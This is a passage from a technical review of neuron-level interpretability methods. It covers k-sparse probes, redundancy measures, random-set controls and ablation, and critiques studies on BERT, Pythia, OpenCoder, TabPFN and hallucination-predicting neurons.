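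Very weak units can also be accurate in combination. A unit with an AUROC of 0.53 has a d′ of only 0.106, but 1,000 such units with independent errors have a combined d′² of 11.3 and an AUROC of 0.99. With 100 examples of each class, a useless unit's score varies by about 0.04 from sample to sample, so you could hardly tell any of these units from noise by its rank.

### Adding units to the probe

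The most direct test is to train k-sparse probes for increasing values of k and plot their scores on the reporting data. Gurnee and colleagues did this for every k-sparse experiment on model size, with k between 1 and 256. Converting each AUROC to d′² makes the curve easier to interpret. d′² grows in proportion to k when the units are equally good and have independent errors, but hardly changes when they are near copies.

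A steeply rising curve shows that the units work better together than alone, but the added units may not represent part of the concept. Unit B in the example above, for instance, raises the score by cancelling noise. A curve that is flat from k = 1 could mean either that the other units are copies of the first or that they are useless.

The order in which units are added also affects the curve. If a one-by-one ranking places ten copies of a unit with a d′ of 2 ahead of an independent unit with a d′ of 1, the AUROC stays at 0.92 up to k = 10 and rises to 0.94 at k = 11. A researcher who stopped at ten would conclude that one unit was enough, whereas a joint search would add the independent unit second.

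### Correlation within each class

A researcher can also measure ρ directly by correlating each pair of top units, separately for positives and negatives. If the classes are pooled in a balanced data set, two units with a d′ of 2 have a correlation of 0.5 even when their errors are independent. *Neural population coding* makes the corresponding distinction in neuroscience between signal correlation, which measures whether two neurons prefer the same stimuli, and noise correlation, which measures whether they vary together when the stimulus is fixed.

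Units whose activation falls when the concept is present need their signs reversed before correlations are computed. Otherwise, a copy with the opposite sign will look like a unit with opposite errors. Even then, a high correlation implies redundancy only if the two units detect the concept about equally well. A and B, for example, have a correlation of 0.9 but are far more useful together than either is alone.

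Small correlations between units can matter but are hard to measure. With 50 examples in a class, the estimate for one pair has a standard error of about 0.14, too large to distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from zero. Yet for 100 units, each with a d′ of 1, raising the correlation between every pair from 0 to 0.1 reduces the combined d′² from 100 to 9.2. Averaging over many pairs improves the estimate, but the k-sparse curve is usually a better guide to the effect of many small correlations.

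### Removing the best units

To find out whether the rest of the layer holds the same information, the researcher removes the top units, fits a new probe to what remains, scores it on the reporting data, and repeats. If one unit holds all the information, the score falls to chance after the first removal. If 30 units each hold a copy, the score barely changes until the last of them is removed.

Removing a single unit is a poor test of redundancy. An encyclopedia entry, *Feature Selection* (2016), calls a feature redundant if it is relevant by itself but removing it doesn't affect performance. Ten independent units, each with a d′ of 1, nearly meet this definition, since removing one lowers the AUROC only from 0.987 to 0.983. But removing nine lowers it to 0.76.

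Large groups of weak units can also appear to repeat the same information when they don't. Suppose 1,000 independent units each have an AUROC of 0.53 and together reach 0.99. If the researcher removes 500 of them, the other 500 still reach 0.95. The AUROC changes little because it is close to its ceiling, but d′² falls by half because the two halves have unrelated errors and each contributes separate information.

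Removal is most informative alongside the score of a probe on the removed units. The table assumes that all the probes had enough data.

| Probe on the top ten | Probe on the rest | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the whole layer | Near chance | Concentrated in the top ten |
| As good as the whole layer | As good as the whole layer | Repeated outside the top ten |
| Clearly worse | As good as the whole layer | Spread widely, with the top ten dispensable |
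| Clearly worse | Clearly worse | Top ten and the rest hold different parts |

In the first row, the ten could still be copies of one another, which the k-sparse curve would reveal.

A new probe has to be trained after each removal, because the old probe's score only shows how much that probe relied on the missing units. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2022) tried both reusing the old probe and training a new one in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*. They trained a probe to predict parts of speech from all 13 layers of BERT, 9,984 residual-stream dimensions in total, and ranked the dimensions by the probe's weights. In one experiment, they kept 20% of the dimensions, set the rest to zero and used the same probe. In another, they kept only 5% and trained a new probe.

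| Dimensions kept | Accuracy of the old probe, 20% kept | Accuracy of a new probe, 5% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 90.2% | 95.9% |
| Random | 28.5% | 94.1% |
| Bottom | 16.9% | 93.2% |

The probe that used all the dimensions had an accuracy of 96.2%. The information seems to be in the top fifth of the dimensions under the first procedure, but under the second, even the lowest-ranked twentieth contains nearly enough information to match that accuracy.

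The random and bottom sets may partly encode which word is present rather than its part of speech. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can usually predict its part of speech by memorization. Durrani and colleagues checked for this with a control task that used random word labels, as Antverg and Belinkov did. Accuracy was higher on the real task than on the control by 14 points with all the dimensions and by 32 points with the top 5%, so the probe on all the dimensions was much better at memorizing.

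### Random sets as a control

A random-set control shows how well a probe does on units chosen at random. The researcher draws, for example, 250 random sets of k units, trains the same type of probe on each, and compares their scores with the selected set's score. Each random set should contain as many units from each layer as the selected set does. Otherwise, the selected units may score higher only because they come from layers where the concept is easier to read.

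Random sets score well only if a large share of the units are informative. Suppose a layer of 8,000 units contains ten copies of a French detector and no other units that help identify French. A random set of 100 units has a 12% chance of including a copy, so most sets will score near chance even though the layer repeats the information ten times. If 2,000 units are copies, a random set of ten will include at least one 94% of the time.

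When random sets do well, the researcher still has to check whether their units repeat information or add to it, and the change in d′² as the sets grow is again a good guide. In the residual stream, the choice of axes may also help explain why random sets do well. A direction usually involves most of the coordinates, so a random selection will pick up some of almost any concept. This may have helped the random 5% in BERT.

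### A probe on the whole layer

To judge whether a few units hold nearly all of a layer's information, a researcher needs an estimate of the total, usually from a single probe trained on all the units. But a probe with 8,000 weights can fit chance patterns in its training data and do badly on new examples. Its score then underestimates the total, which makes a small set of units look more complete than it is.

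The size of the effect is easy to estimate for a simple probe that weights each unit by its measured difference in class means. Suppose D units have equal variance and independent errors, and their true squared separations add up to Δ². With n training examples of each class, each measured difference has an error variance of 2/n, and the probe's separation on new data is about

d′ = Δ² / √(Δ² + 2D/n).

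If one unit has an AUROC of 0.97 and the other 7,999 are useless, Δ² is 7.07. With 50 training examples of each class, the probe on the whole layer has an AUROC of 0.61, far below the best unit's. Its AUROC rises to 0.85 with 1,000 examples of each class and 0.96 with 10,000.

A penalty on large weights, tuned on the fitting data, reduces overfitting. It also helps to train the probe on a quarter, half and then all of the examples. If the score is still rising when all the examples are used, it underestimates what the layer contains. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical hallucination, selected and random sets converged near 300 neurons. In all four models, the whole layer scored lower than 500 random neurons, and overfitting may explain why.

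A linear probe can also miss information however much data it is trained on. If a concept is present when exactly one of two neurons is active, and all four combinations of active and inactive are equally common, each neuron has an AUROC of 0.5, and so does every linear probe on the pair.

### Unions and intersections

If a single unit predicts a concept badly and several units predict it well, the concept may be in superposition, with polysemantic neurons each contributing a little. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the label may instead be a union or an intersection of narrower concepts, each with its own monosemantic neuron.

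The concept "athlete" is a union if the layer has ten neurons, each for athletes in a different sport. Each neuron has an AUROC of 0.55, but a probe that adds up k of them reaches 0.5 + 0.05k, which is 1.00 when k is 10. Ten normally distributed units with the same scores and independent errors would reach 0.65. The sports neurons do better because an athlete who activates one of them activates none of the others. Among athletes, this gives each pair a correlation of −1/9, which makes the denominator 1 + (k − 1)ρ zero when k is 10 and removes the limit on d′².

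Co-activation is therefore a good test for a union. The researcher sets a threshold for each of the top units and counts how many are active on each positive example. The count is usually one for a union with little overlap, and several for copies or superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all activate on the phrase "social security". Each also activates on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

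The test fails for an intersection because every living female soccer player activates the neurons for living people, women and soccer players, just as every "social security" activates its three polysemantic neurons. The k-sparse curve doesn't distinguish an intersection from superposition either. With the balanced data used earlier, the AUROC for living female soccer players rises from 0.79 with one neuron to 0.93 with two and 1.00 with three, as it might for superposition.

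The two kinds of neuron differ in which negative examples activate them. The neuron for women is active on women who don't play soccer, while a polysemantic neuron is active on a mixture of things with no obvious connection. If the researcher has labels for the narrower concepts, the surest check is to score each neuron against them. Otherwise, the researcher has to guess the concepts from the false positives. The parts may also be in different layers, in which case no test within one layer would find them all. Gurnee and colleagues leave this complication for future work.

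Unions may explain why some labels need so many units. Durrani and colleagues found that as few as ten dimensions could capture words such as determiners and numbers, while nouns and verbs needed many more. "Noun" covers many words and uses, so it could easily be a union. Large sparse autoencoders tend to make unions more common by splitting a concept among several narrower latents.

### Early studies of redundancy

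The studies that first described language models as highly redundant defined redundancy broadly. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) studied residual-stream dimensions from all layers of BERT and XLNet, another early transformer. They computed the correlation between every pair of dimensions over about 44,000 tokens, grouped correlated dimensions into clusters, and kept one at random from each cluster. They could discard 85% of the dimensions in BERT and 92% in XLNet without lowering the average accuracy of classifiers for eleven tasks.

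That doesn't mean 85% of the dimensions were copies, because Dalvi and colleagues allowed dimensions with absolute correlations of only about 0.3 in the same cluster (a distance of up to 0.7, where distance is one minus the absolute correlation). Ten units that each have a d′ of 1, with within-class correlations of 0.3, have a joint AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for each alone. Durrani and colleagues later lost only two points of accuracy with a random 5% of BERT's dimensions, so keeping a random 15% might have worked about as well as clustering.

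At a stricter threshold, about 95% of the clusters contained dimensions from a single layer or from adjacent ones. This is unsurprising because a coordinate in a residual stream often changes little from one layer to the next.

Dalvi and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of dimensions that kept 97% of the full accuracy on each task. BERT needed 290 for parts of speech and 750 for dividing sentences into phrases, but only 10 to recognize duplicate questions. They had already fine-tuned the model on the question task, which probably helped to concentrate the relevant information in fewer dimensions. They concluded that at least 92% of the dimensions were redundant for any one task, but they explicitly counted irrelevant dimensions as redundant. By this definition, a layer would be almost 100% redundant if one unit held the concept and the rest were useless.

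Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, skipped the selection step and used only random sets of neurons from a single layer. They studied 30 image models, mostly in the layer just before the output. In ResNet50, a random 20% of that layer's 2,048 neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy at sorting small images into ten categories. Results varied little between random draws, so they concluded that the redundancy was "diffused" through the layer.

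Their measure is the share of neurons a researcher can discard at random while keeping a fraction δ of the full accuracy:

DR = 1 − (smallest sufficient number of neurons) / (number of neurons in the layer).

With δ = 0.9, ResNet50 scored 0.90 on the ten categories and on pet breeds, 0.50 on a hundred categories, and 0.20 on flower types. The same layer could therefore lose nine in ten of its neurons for pet breeds but only two in ten for flower types. Narrower versions of the layer were less redundant, and one with eight neurons needed almost all of them.

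A δ of 0.9 is lenient. If the full layer has an accuracy of 95%, a set of neurons with 85.5% accuracy passes, although it makes nearly three times as many errors. Nanda and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy falls mainly on a few classes, which suggests that some of the discarded neurons held information the others lacked. But a random set of more than about 20% of the neurons did nearly as well as the same number of principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. This suggests that much of the useful variation is repeated throughout the layer.

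They conjectured that diffused redundancy is a natural consequence of wide layers, partly because training methods designed to make neurons less dependent on one another had almost no effect on it. But further training can remove some forms of redundancy without changing the width. After Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned XLNet to classify sentiment, the accuracy of predicting parts of speech from its lowest-ranked 5% of dimensions fell from 91% to 35%, while accuracy from the top 5% was still 95%. BERT's lowest-ranked dimensions were unaffected.

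### Predicting false answers

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (*NeuroActiSep*, 2026) applied random-set controls to MLP neurons in three newer instruction-tuned language models (Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B). They used the last token of the prompt, after the question and just before the model's answer, to try to predict whether that answer would be false.

In these models, a neuron's activation is a product of two numbers. One is the gate value g after it passes through a nonlinearity, and the other comes from a separate set of weights. Derogar Odolou and colleagues subtracted g from the activation a and scored each neuron by

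|mean of (a − g) on false answers − mean of (a − g) on true answers| × ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector of weights through which the neuron writes to the residual stream. This is an absolute mean difference that gives extra credit to neurons with a large effect on the stream.

They chose neurons using 8,000 questions from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts. Half the questions had true answers and half had false ones. In each of three rounds of cross-validation, they ranked the neurons on two thirds of the data, keeping all paraphrases of a fact together. They selected as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions (4,096 in Mistral, about 1% of its neurons). They compared this set with 50 random sets of the same size from all layers, and with several other controls.

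| Inputs to the linear probe | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons, average | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Final residual stream | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |
| Low-scoring neurons with high variance | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest-scoring neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

Random sets of neurons did at least as well as the selected ones, by a margin that is tiny for Mistral and 0.015 for the other two models. So although the selected neurons beat the residual stream in every model, this doesn't show that selection found the neurons that matter. The lowest-scoring neurons were nearly useless, unlike the bottom dimensions of BERT. Scale may be part of the reason, since the linear probe penalized large weights and its inputs were not standardized, which handicaps neurons with small values. But scale can't be the whole explanation,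 because the high-variance neurons also did badly.

Shared errors could explain why random neurons beat selected ones. The selected neurons come mostly from the upper layers, and Derogar Odolou and colleagues suspect that many of them carry overlapping information. Suppose each selected neuron has a d′ of 0.5 and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, while each random neuron has a d′ of 0.2 and their errors have a correlation of 0.02. With four neurons each, the selected set has an AUROC of 0.71 and the random set 0.61. The two sets are equal at about 71 neurons each, and at 4,000 the random set has an AUROC of 0.84 and the selected set 0.79.

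They tested smaller sets of neurons on two other collections of questions, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, without choosing the neurons again. For sets of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 neurons, they drew 250 random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average for every model at every size, with the largest advantage in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, they were ahead up to 64 neurons for Mistral and slightly ahead up to 128 for Llama, but never ahead for Qwen.

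The Qwen result doesn't necessarily mean that the model's information is evenly spread. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and neurons that distinguish true from false answers about simple facts may not be the best ones for those questions. TruthfulQA also has only 817 questions, so small differences are uncertain. The CounterFact comparison did not match layers, so some of the random sets' advantage may come from including more neurons from the middle of the model.

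On TriviaQA, the best selected sets had 512 neurons for Mistral and 256 for Qwen and Llama, and adding more didn't help. AUROC still had room to rise, since scores were only around 0.8. Adding a second group of neurons that was as informative as the first and had independent errors would raise it from 0.80 to 0.88. The additional neurons must therefore be much less informative, share the errors of those already in the probe, or cause it to overfit. Shared errors are plausible, since some false answers may be undetectable from any neuron before the model starts to write.

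## What rankings of neurons have found

Most studies that rank units find small sets that predict a concept nearly as well as the whole model does. The size of these sets varies widely, partly because some concepts seem to involve more units than others, and partly because researchers rank different kinds of units and use different cutoffs.

### Linguistic properties in early language models

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) introduced the method of training a probe on all of a model's units and ranking the units by their weights in the probe. They applied it to translation and language models, then removed the top-ranked units to see how much the models' own performance dropped.

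Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, used the method to count how many units a linguistic task needs. They studied BERT, XLNet, the recurrent network ELMo, and a transformer version of ELMo. Their units were the coordinates of the layers' outputs, pooled across all layers, not MLP neurons. They trained new probes on increasingly large sets of the top-ranked units until accuracy came within half a point of a probe trained on all the units.

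| Task (units in the model) | ELMo (3,072) | Transformer ELMo (7,168) | BERT (9,984) | XLNet (9,984) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 368 | 430 | 400 | 400 |
| Semantic tags | 307 | 716 | 400 | 400 |
| Dividing sentences into phrases | 983 | 860 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Each word's grammatical role | 1,014 | 2,365 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| The same, within 2 points | 675 | 716 | 698 | 734 |

The ranking comes from probes fitted to training data and the accuracies come from a blind test set, so choosing the units didn't inflate the accuracies. Tasks that depend on sentence structure needed 2 to 5.5 times as many units as part-of-speech tagging. But these counts are for whole tasks, not single concepts. Part-of-speech tagging uses about 45 tags, and the method picks units for each tag in turn. If no two tags shared a unit, a set of 400 would contain about nine per tag.

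The counts also depend heavily on the tolerance. When Durrani and colleagues accepted a loss of 2 points instead of half a point, the number of BERT units needed for grammatical roles fell from 1,500 to 698. On the test set, a probe using those 698 units scored 0.43 points below the full probe, which is within the stricter tolerance.

Another of their results suggests that syntax is more spread out than parts of speech. When they reused BERT's original probe for grammatical roles with only 20% of the units, it scored 75% with the top units and 71% with random ones, a far smaller gap than for parts of speech. However, they chose the probe's penalty partly to maximize the gap in accuracy between the top and bottom 20% of units. This favors probes that rely on few units, so the rankings may exaggerate how concentrated the information is.

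The number of units needed also differed between labels within a task, from few for interjections to many for verbs. In their later paper, Durrani and colleagues found a similar contrast between months of the year, which needed few, and locations, which needed many. They describe the first kind as closed classes, which rarely gain new words, and the second as open classes. English has twelve month names, so a probe can recognize them by memorizing words. The contrast may therefore reflect how many words a label covers as well as how the model represents its meaning.

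Torroba Hennigen and colleagues probed for grammatical attributes such as tense, number and case in 36 languages. In BERT, an average of 35 of the 768 dimensions were enough to give what they considered a reasonable amount of information about an attribute, and further dimensions added little. Two dimensions largely separated the English past tense from the present. The older system fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, almost always needed fewer dimensions than BERT.

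It is unclear how special the 35 dimensions are. Fan and colleagues found that a classifier on 100 random BERT dimensions could predict parts of speech with 92% accuracy, so many other sets of 35 might do nearly as well. Accuracy can also mislead without a baseline. For Latin, the probe averaged slightly over 65%, but always guessing the most common value would have done as well, and the mutual information was roughly zero.

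Torroba Hennigen and colleagues chose dimensions by their performance on data held out from fitting the probe, and they also reported scores on held-out data. If both steps used the same data, the reported scores would be somewhat too high. Their accuracy measure is biased upward in either case, because it assigns each set of dimensions the highest accuracy that any of its subsets achieved. This keeps the score from falling when an added dimension causes overfitting, but it also means that a subset's lucky result can raise the score.

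The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) concludes from this research that a small set of neurons can be enough for a concept, and that information is also distributed redundantly through the network. Both can be true if many different small sets are each enough.

### Phrases and contexts in Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues studied MLP neurons, whose axes are less arbitrary than those of a layer's output. They used seven Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order. The models range from 70 million parameters, with 12,288 neurons across six layers, to 6.9 billion parameters, with 524,288 neurons across 32 layers. The concepts they tested included natural and programming languages, parts of speech, compound words, features of LaTeX documents and facts about people. They selected neurons using training data and computed F1 on a separate test set.

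Compound words rarely had a single neuron that clearly outscored all others. In early layers of the 1-billion-parameter model, one to five neurons usually scored notably higher than the rest, but all of the top fifty still had high F1 scores. Several polysemantic neurons can together identify a phrase that none of them identifies alone, as three do for "social security". Suppose each of three neurons responds to that phrase and, independently of the other two, to 1% of all other phrases. All three would then respond together to only one other phrase in a million. This works well for phrases because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so two phrases never activate the neurons at once.

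Gurnee and colleagues also trained probes on larger and larger sets of these neurons. The loss on test data fell along a power law and then abruptly levelled off. They suggest this point may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a phrase. It could also reflect the limits of the test, which only required the probe to tell each phrase from near misses.

A neuron's strongest activations give little idea of how many phrases it responds to. One neuron in the smallest model activates for "prime factors" and many other phrases. When Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on 10 billion tokens, 16 of this neuron's 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who looked only at those 20 would probably have concluded that the neuron responds mainly to German.

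*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) reports that even neurons highly salient for one concept consistently respond to others. It also reports that each concept tends to produce activations in its own range, with little overlap. AUROC can miss this information, as it did for the dimension that was zero only on French. For example, if a neuron's activation is near 1 on sport, 2 on politics and 3 on science, and the topics are equally common, its AUROC for politics is 0.5.

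For broad contexts, Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that did much better. They found the French neuron by searching over passages in nine languages, using activations averaged over each passage. They then recorded its activation on every token, which showed that it doesn't respond only to French nouns. Another neuron, in the seventh layer of the 1-billion-parameter model, activates on the word "return" only in code written in Go, although many programming languages use the word. A third neuron activates on US patent documents. All the passages in the French search were parliamentary proceedings, so some neurons it found might respond to style or topic as well as language.

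To find out whether the models use these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues set each one to zero for every token and measured the change in loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Zeroing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss on other text barely changed.

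The larger model has 43 times as many neurons, and the effect was 40 times smaller there. The French neuron may therefore be about equally important in both models, relative to an average neuron. But this rests on only two models, and the larger one may have other neurons that detect French.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for a single neuron that responds to false statements in CounterFact but did not find one. CounterFact is a collection of simple facts that Derogar Odolou and colleagues later used to predict false answers. Probes on small sets of neurons did poorly, and scores kept rising until about 1,024 neurons, when accuracy reached 90% in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this probe detected endings to which the model gave a low probability, rather than falsehood. Detecting prefixes and suffixes also took many neurons, perhaps because the vector for each token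 already identifies them.

The neurons for facts about people predicted gender, occupation and whether someone was alive, but removing them one at a time hardly changed the model's answers about those facts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that earlier parts of the network may already have computed the fact, so that the neuron only responds to it, or that other neurons may hold the same information.

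### The effect of model size

To compare models of different sizes, Gurnee and colleagues started with probes on 256 neurons and reduced the number step by step to one. On average, probes on larger models needed fewer neurons to perform equally well, but this varied by concept. Programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated in larger models. Parts of speech and compound words changed little, and some of the simplest properties of tokens were most concentrated in the smallest models.

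Increasing a model's size may affect how concentrated concepts are in two opposite ways. If models learn concepts in order of usefulness, larger models will represent rarer ones and may give some of them a neuron each. But a larger model can also split a broad concept into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python and shouting. A ranking for "all capitals" would then look less concentrated in the larger model, even though each narrower concept has its own neuron.

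Gurnee and colleagues reported the highest test F1 over all layers for each model and concept, which slightly biases the results in favor of larger models. They used the test data to choose the layer, but not the neurons within it. The largest model has 32 layers and the smallest has six. If all layers were equally good and each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best layer's F1 would be too high by about 0.021 in the largest model and 0.013 in the smallest. This difference of 0.008 can't explain large changes with model size, but it could matter for concepts whose scores barely changed.

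Larger layers also contain better neurons by chance, and a separate test set doesn't correct for this because those neurons really are better. Suppose neither the smallest model nor the largest has a neuron dedicated to the concept, and the true separations d′ of the neurons in a layer of either model follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The best of the 2,048 neurons in a layer of the smallest model would have a d′ of about 1.72 and an AUROC of 0.89, while the best of the 16,384 in a layer of the largest would have a d′ of about 1.99 and an AUROC of 0.92.

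Searching the same number of neurons in each model would be a good check. Gurnee and colleagues compared their sparse probes with probes on k random combinations of neurons, but that doesn't control for having more neurons to choose from. For compound words, they also compared the best neurons with the best random combinations. This comes closer to controlling for it, but they report the comparison for only one size of model.

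### Python constructs in OpenCoder

Wilam measured how all 147,456 MLP neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, respond to elements of Python. He generated prompts for 188 constructs, such as the "for" loop and the built-in function "len". He kept the 169 for which at least 80% of the prompts, positive and negative alike, had the same token where he read the activations. To see how repeatable the results were, he generated a second set of prompts for each construct with the same code structures but different names and surroundings.

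The table gives his results for the "for" loop at four stages of training. The first row is the share of the total squared response in the top 5% of neurons (7,373 neurons). The second row is the cosine similarity between the responses to the two sets of prompts. The last row is the proportion of top neurons that the two sets have in common, which would be 0.05 by chance.

| | Untrained | 4 billion tokens | 84 billion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |
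|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the top 5% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Cosine between the two sets | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Overlap of the top 5% | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

At the end of training, the top 5% of neurons have about half of the response to the "for" loop, and the remaining 140,000 have the other half. The response is more concentrated than in the untrained model, but very far from being in a single neuron. The top 5% have a larger share for keywords and built-in names, at 0.67 each, but Wilam gives an untrained value only for the "for" loop, so we can't tell how much of the 0.67 is due to training.

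Part of the rise from 0.39 may come from a cleaner signal rather than greater concentration. If each set of prompts adds independent noise of the same size, the cosine is approximately the share of the squared response that isn't noise. Under that assumption, noise makes up about 57% of the untrained model's squared response and under 2% of the trained model's. Normally distributed noise would put only 28% of the squared response in the top 5%, so it could make the untrained model look less concentrated than it is. Subtracting the noise from both models would give a fairer comparison.

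The overlap between the two prompt sets is also somewhat too high, because both sets use the same eight code structures for each construct. When Wilam resampled the structures, the overlap early in training, averaged across constructs, fell from 0.84 to 0.74. This is still far above chance, so the method finds many of the same neurons each time. But it uses the same prompts to pick the top neurons and to measure their share of the response, so noise could inflate the share slightly.

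Changing the unit of measurement can change which neurons rank highest more than generating new prompts does. Wilam divides each neuron's response by its usual variation at similar positions, distinguishing four kinds of token and five parts of the prompt. With fewer distinctions, the median overlap with the original top neurons was 0.73 to 0.87, depending on which distinctions he dropped. The overlap was lower than that between the two prompt sets for 78 to 167 of the 169 constructs, again depending on which he dropped.

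Changing the proportions of different kinds of prompt also had a larger effect than generating new prompts, by a median factor of 2.3. For eight constructs that contain other statements, including the "for" loop, the positive and negative prompts also differed in the surrounding code, so some of the top neurons may respond to statements that often accompany a loop.

Python uses the word "for" both in loops and in comprehensions, which build a list in a single expression. The top neurons for the two uses overlapped by only about 0.26. The overlap was 0.49 between loops inside a function and loops at the outermost level of a file, which begin with different tokens. The model therefore seems to have no single set of neurons for either the word or the idea of a loop. The top neurons for loops also tended to rank highly for many other constructs, and they were present in every layer.

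Wilam then set all the top neurons for a construct to zero and compared the result with zeroing random sets of the same size. He did this for 16 constructs where Python's grammar determines the next token. At the end of training, zeroing the top neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing random ones. A rise of 0.40 nats multiplies the geometric mean probability of the correct token by 0.67. The effect was larger than the random average for 14 of the 16 constructs, and larger than the effect of each of 320 random sets for eight.

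This is good evidence that the top neurons matter as a group, but it can't show that any single neuron does. It also doesn't show that they matter specifically for that construct, because many of them serve several constructs and removing them might damage code prediction in general. A stronger control would remove the top neurons for a different construct and measure the loss at the same positions.

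Linear probes gave Wilam little information about how training changed these representations. In the untrained model, a probe on one layer's residual stream distinguished positive from negative prompts with a median accuracy of 0.65. The median was 0.998 at the first checkpoint after training began, and accuracy stayed near 1 from then on. A whole-layer probe can't rank 169 constructs if nearly all of them score above 0.99. The probe's margin, which measures how far examples lie from its decision boundary, kept changing during training.

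### Diagnostic codes in tabular models

Knauer and Rodner searched 2,304 units across the outputs of 12 layers in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. For each of four prediction tasks, they selected one unit and one diagnostic code as a pair.

For patients who might need intensive care, the selected unit responded most selectively to congenital malformations (selectivity 0.73). For hospital admission, the selected unit had a selectivity of 0.62 for transport accidents. Both results were statistically significant, but those for the other two tasks were not. Knauer and Rodner's significance test assumes that scores are independent across units and codes, although they acknowledge that many of the codes are subdivisions of others.

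The paper's measure of how strongly a unit responds to a code, called surprisal, depends only on the unit's rank. It is −log p, where p is the share of units with at least as much mutual information with the code. The top unit for any code therefore scores log 2,304 = 7.74, even if it predicts the code badly. For predicting death or intensive care, the selected unit had this maximum score, but its selectivity was only 0.30 and its p-value was 1.00.

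In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) replaced the rank with the mutual information itself and changed the significance test to one that shuffles the patients' codes and compares each score with the highest score in each shuffle. In a newer version of TabPFN with 24 layers of 192 units, under 1% of the units (at most 46 of 4,608) were significantly salient and selective for particular codes.

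The best pairs now involved cancer, circulatory disease, obesity, depression and a few other conditions. Congenital malformations and transport accidents had disappeared, although the list still included all 24 broad categories of diagnosis. The model, the measure and the minimum number of patients per code had all changed, so it isn't clear which change caused the difference. The first pairs don't seem to be a stable feature of this kind of model.

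Knauer and colleagues also report that sparse probes missed the most selective pairs, and conclude that finding them requires an exhaustive search. This result follows partly from their comparison method. They calculated saliency and selectivity for every pair, then judged the probes by whether they found the pairs with the best values, so no other method could beat the exhaustive search. The probes selected units by how well they predicted a code, which doesn't favor a unit that predicts it slightly less well but responds to no other codes. The result does show that the best predictor of a concept and the unit most specific to it can differ.

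Neither paper describes scoring the selected pairs again on separate patients. The permutation test in the second paper makes it unlikely that all the significant pairs are due to chance, but their scores are probably still too high.

### Differences between concepts, layers and studies

Gurnee and colleagues explain the difference between contexts and phrases by how much harm interference would do. The fact that a text is French is useful to a model at nearly every token, so confusing French with something else would often harm its predictions. Each phrase matters only rarely, and two phrases never end at the same token, so they can share neurons with little harm. If this explanation is right, a concept's frequency and the concepts it appears alongside should predict how concentrated it is better than its abstractness does.

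The difference also depends on the layer. Phrases appeared mainly in the early layers of Pythia and contexts in the middle ones. Gurnee and colleagues looked for further evidence in the weights, using a simple model of how neurons could be shared. Arrange n features evenly around a circle of radius α, only one of which is active at a time. To recover the active feature exactly with a ReLU, the radius and bias b must satisfy

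α²(1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1 and b = −α² cos(2π/n).

As the number of features rises from five to twenty, the bias falls from −0.45 to −19.4 and α² rises from 1.4 to 20.4. Representing more features therefore requires larger weights and more negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in all seven models, most strongly in roughly the first quarter of the layers. They consider it only suggestive, because something other than superposition could produce the same weights.

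The pattern across layers varies among the other studies. Durrani and colleagues found word-level properties in lower layers and syntax in higher ones, which fits the results for Pythia fairly well. Wilam found the neurons for Python loops in every layer, and the selected units in TabPFN came from early, middle and late layers.

The numbers of units are harder to compare. Wilam chose 5% of the model as his cutoff, which gave 7,373 neurons, whereas the 400 units for parts of speech are the smallest set that met an accuracy target. Layer size also matters, because 256 neurons are one eighth of a layer in the smallest Pythia model but one sixty-fourth in the largest.

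The studies also differ in what they ranked and in whether they used separate data to report the scores.

| Study | Units | Data for choosing and scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Durrani and colleagues | Layer outputs | Ranked on training data, scored on a blind test set |
| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | Word vectors | Both used data held out from fitting the probe |
| Gurnee and colleagues | MLP neurons | Chosen on training data, but best layer chosen by test score |
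| Wilam | MLP neurons | Concentration from the same prompts, overlap from a second set |
| Knauer and Rodner | Layer outputs | No separate data described |
| Knauer and colleagues | Layer outputs | No separate data described, but tested with shuffled labels |

Finding a concept in a small set of layer outputs supports a different conclusion from finding it in a small set of MLP neurons, because the axes of a layer's output are largely arbitrary. The comparison between Pythia models avoids this problem because it uses the same concepts, kind of unit and training text. But it covers only one family of models, the largest of which is small by current standards.

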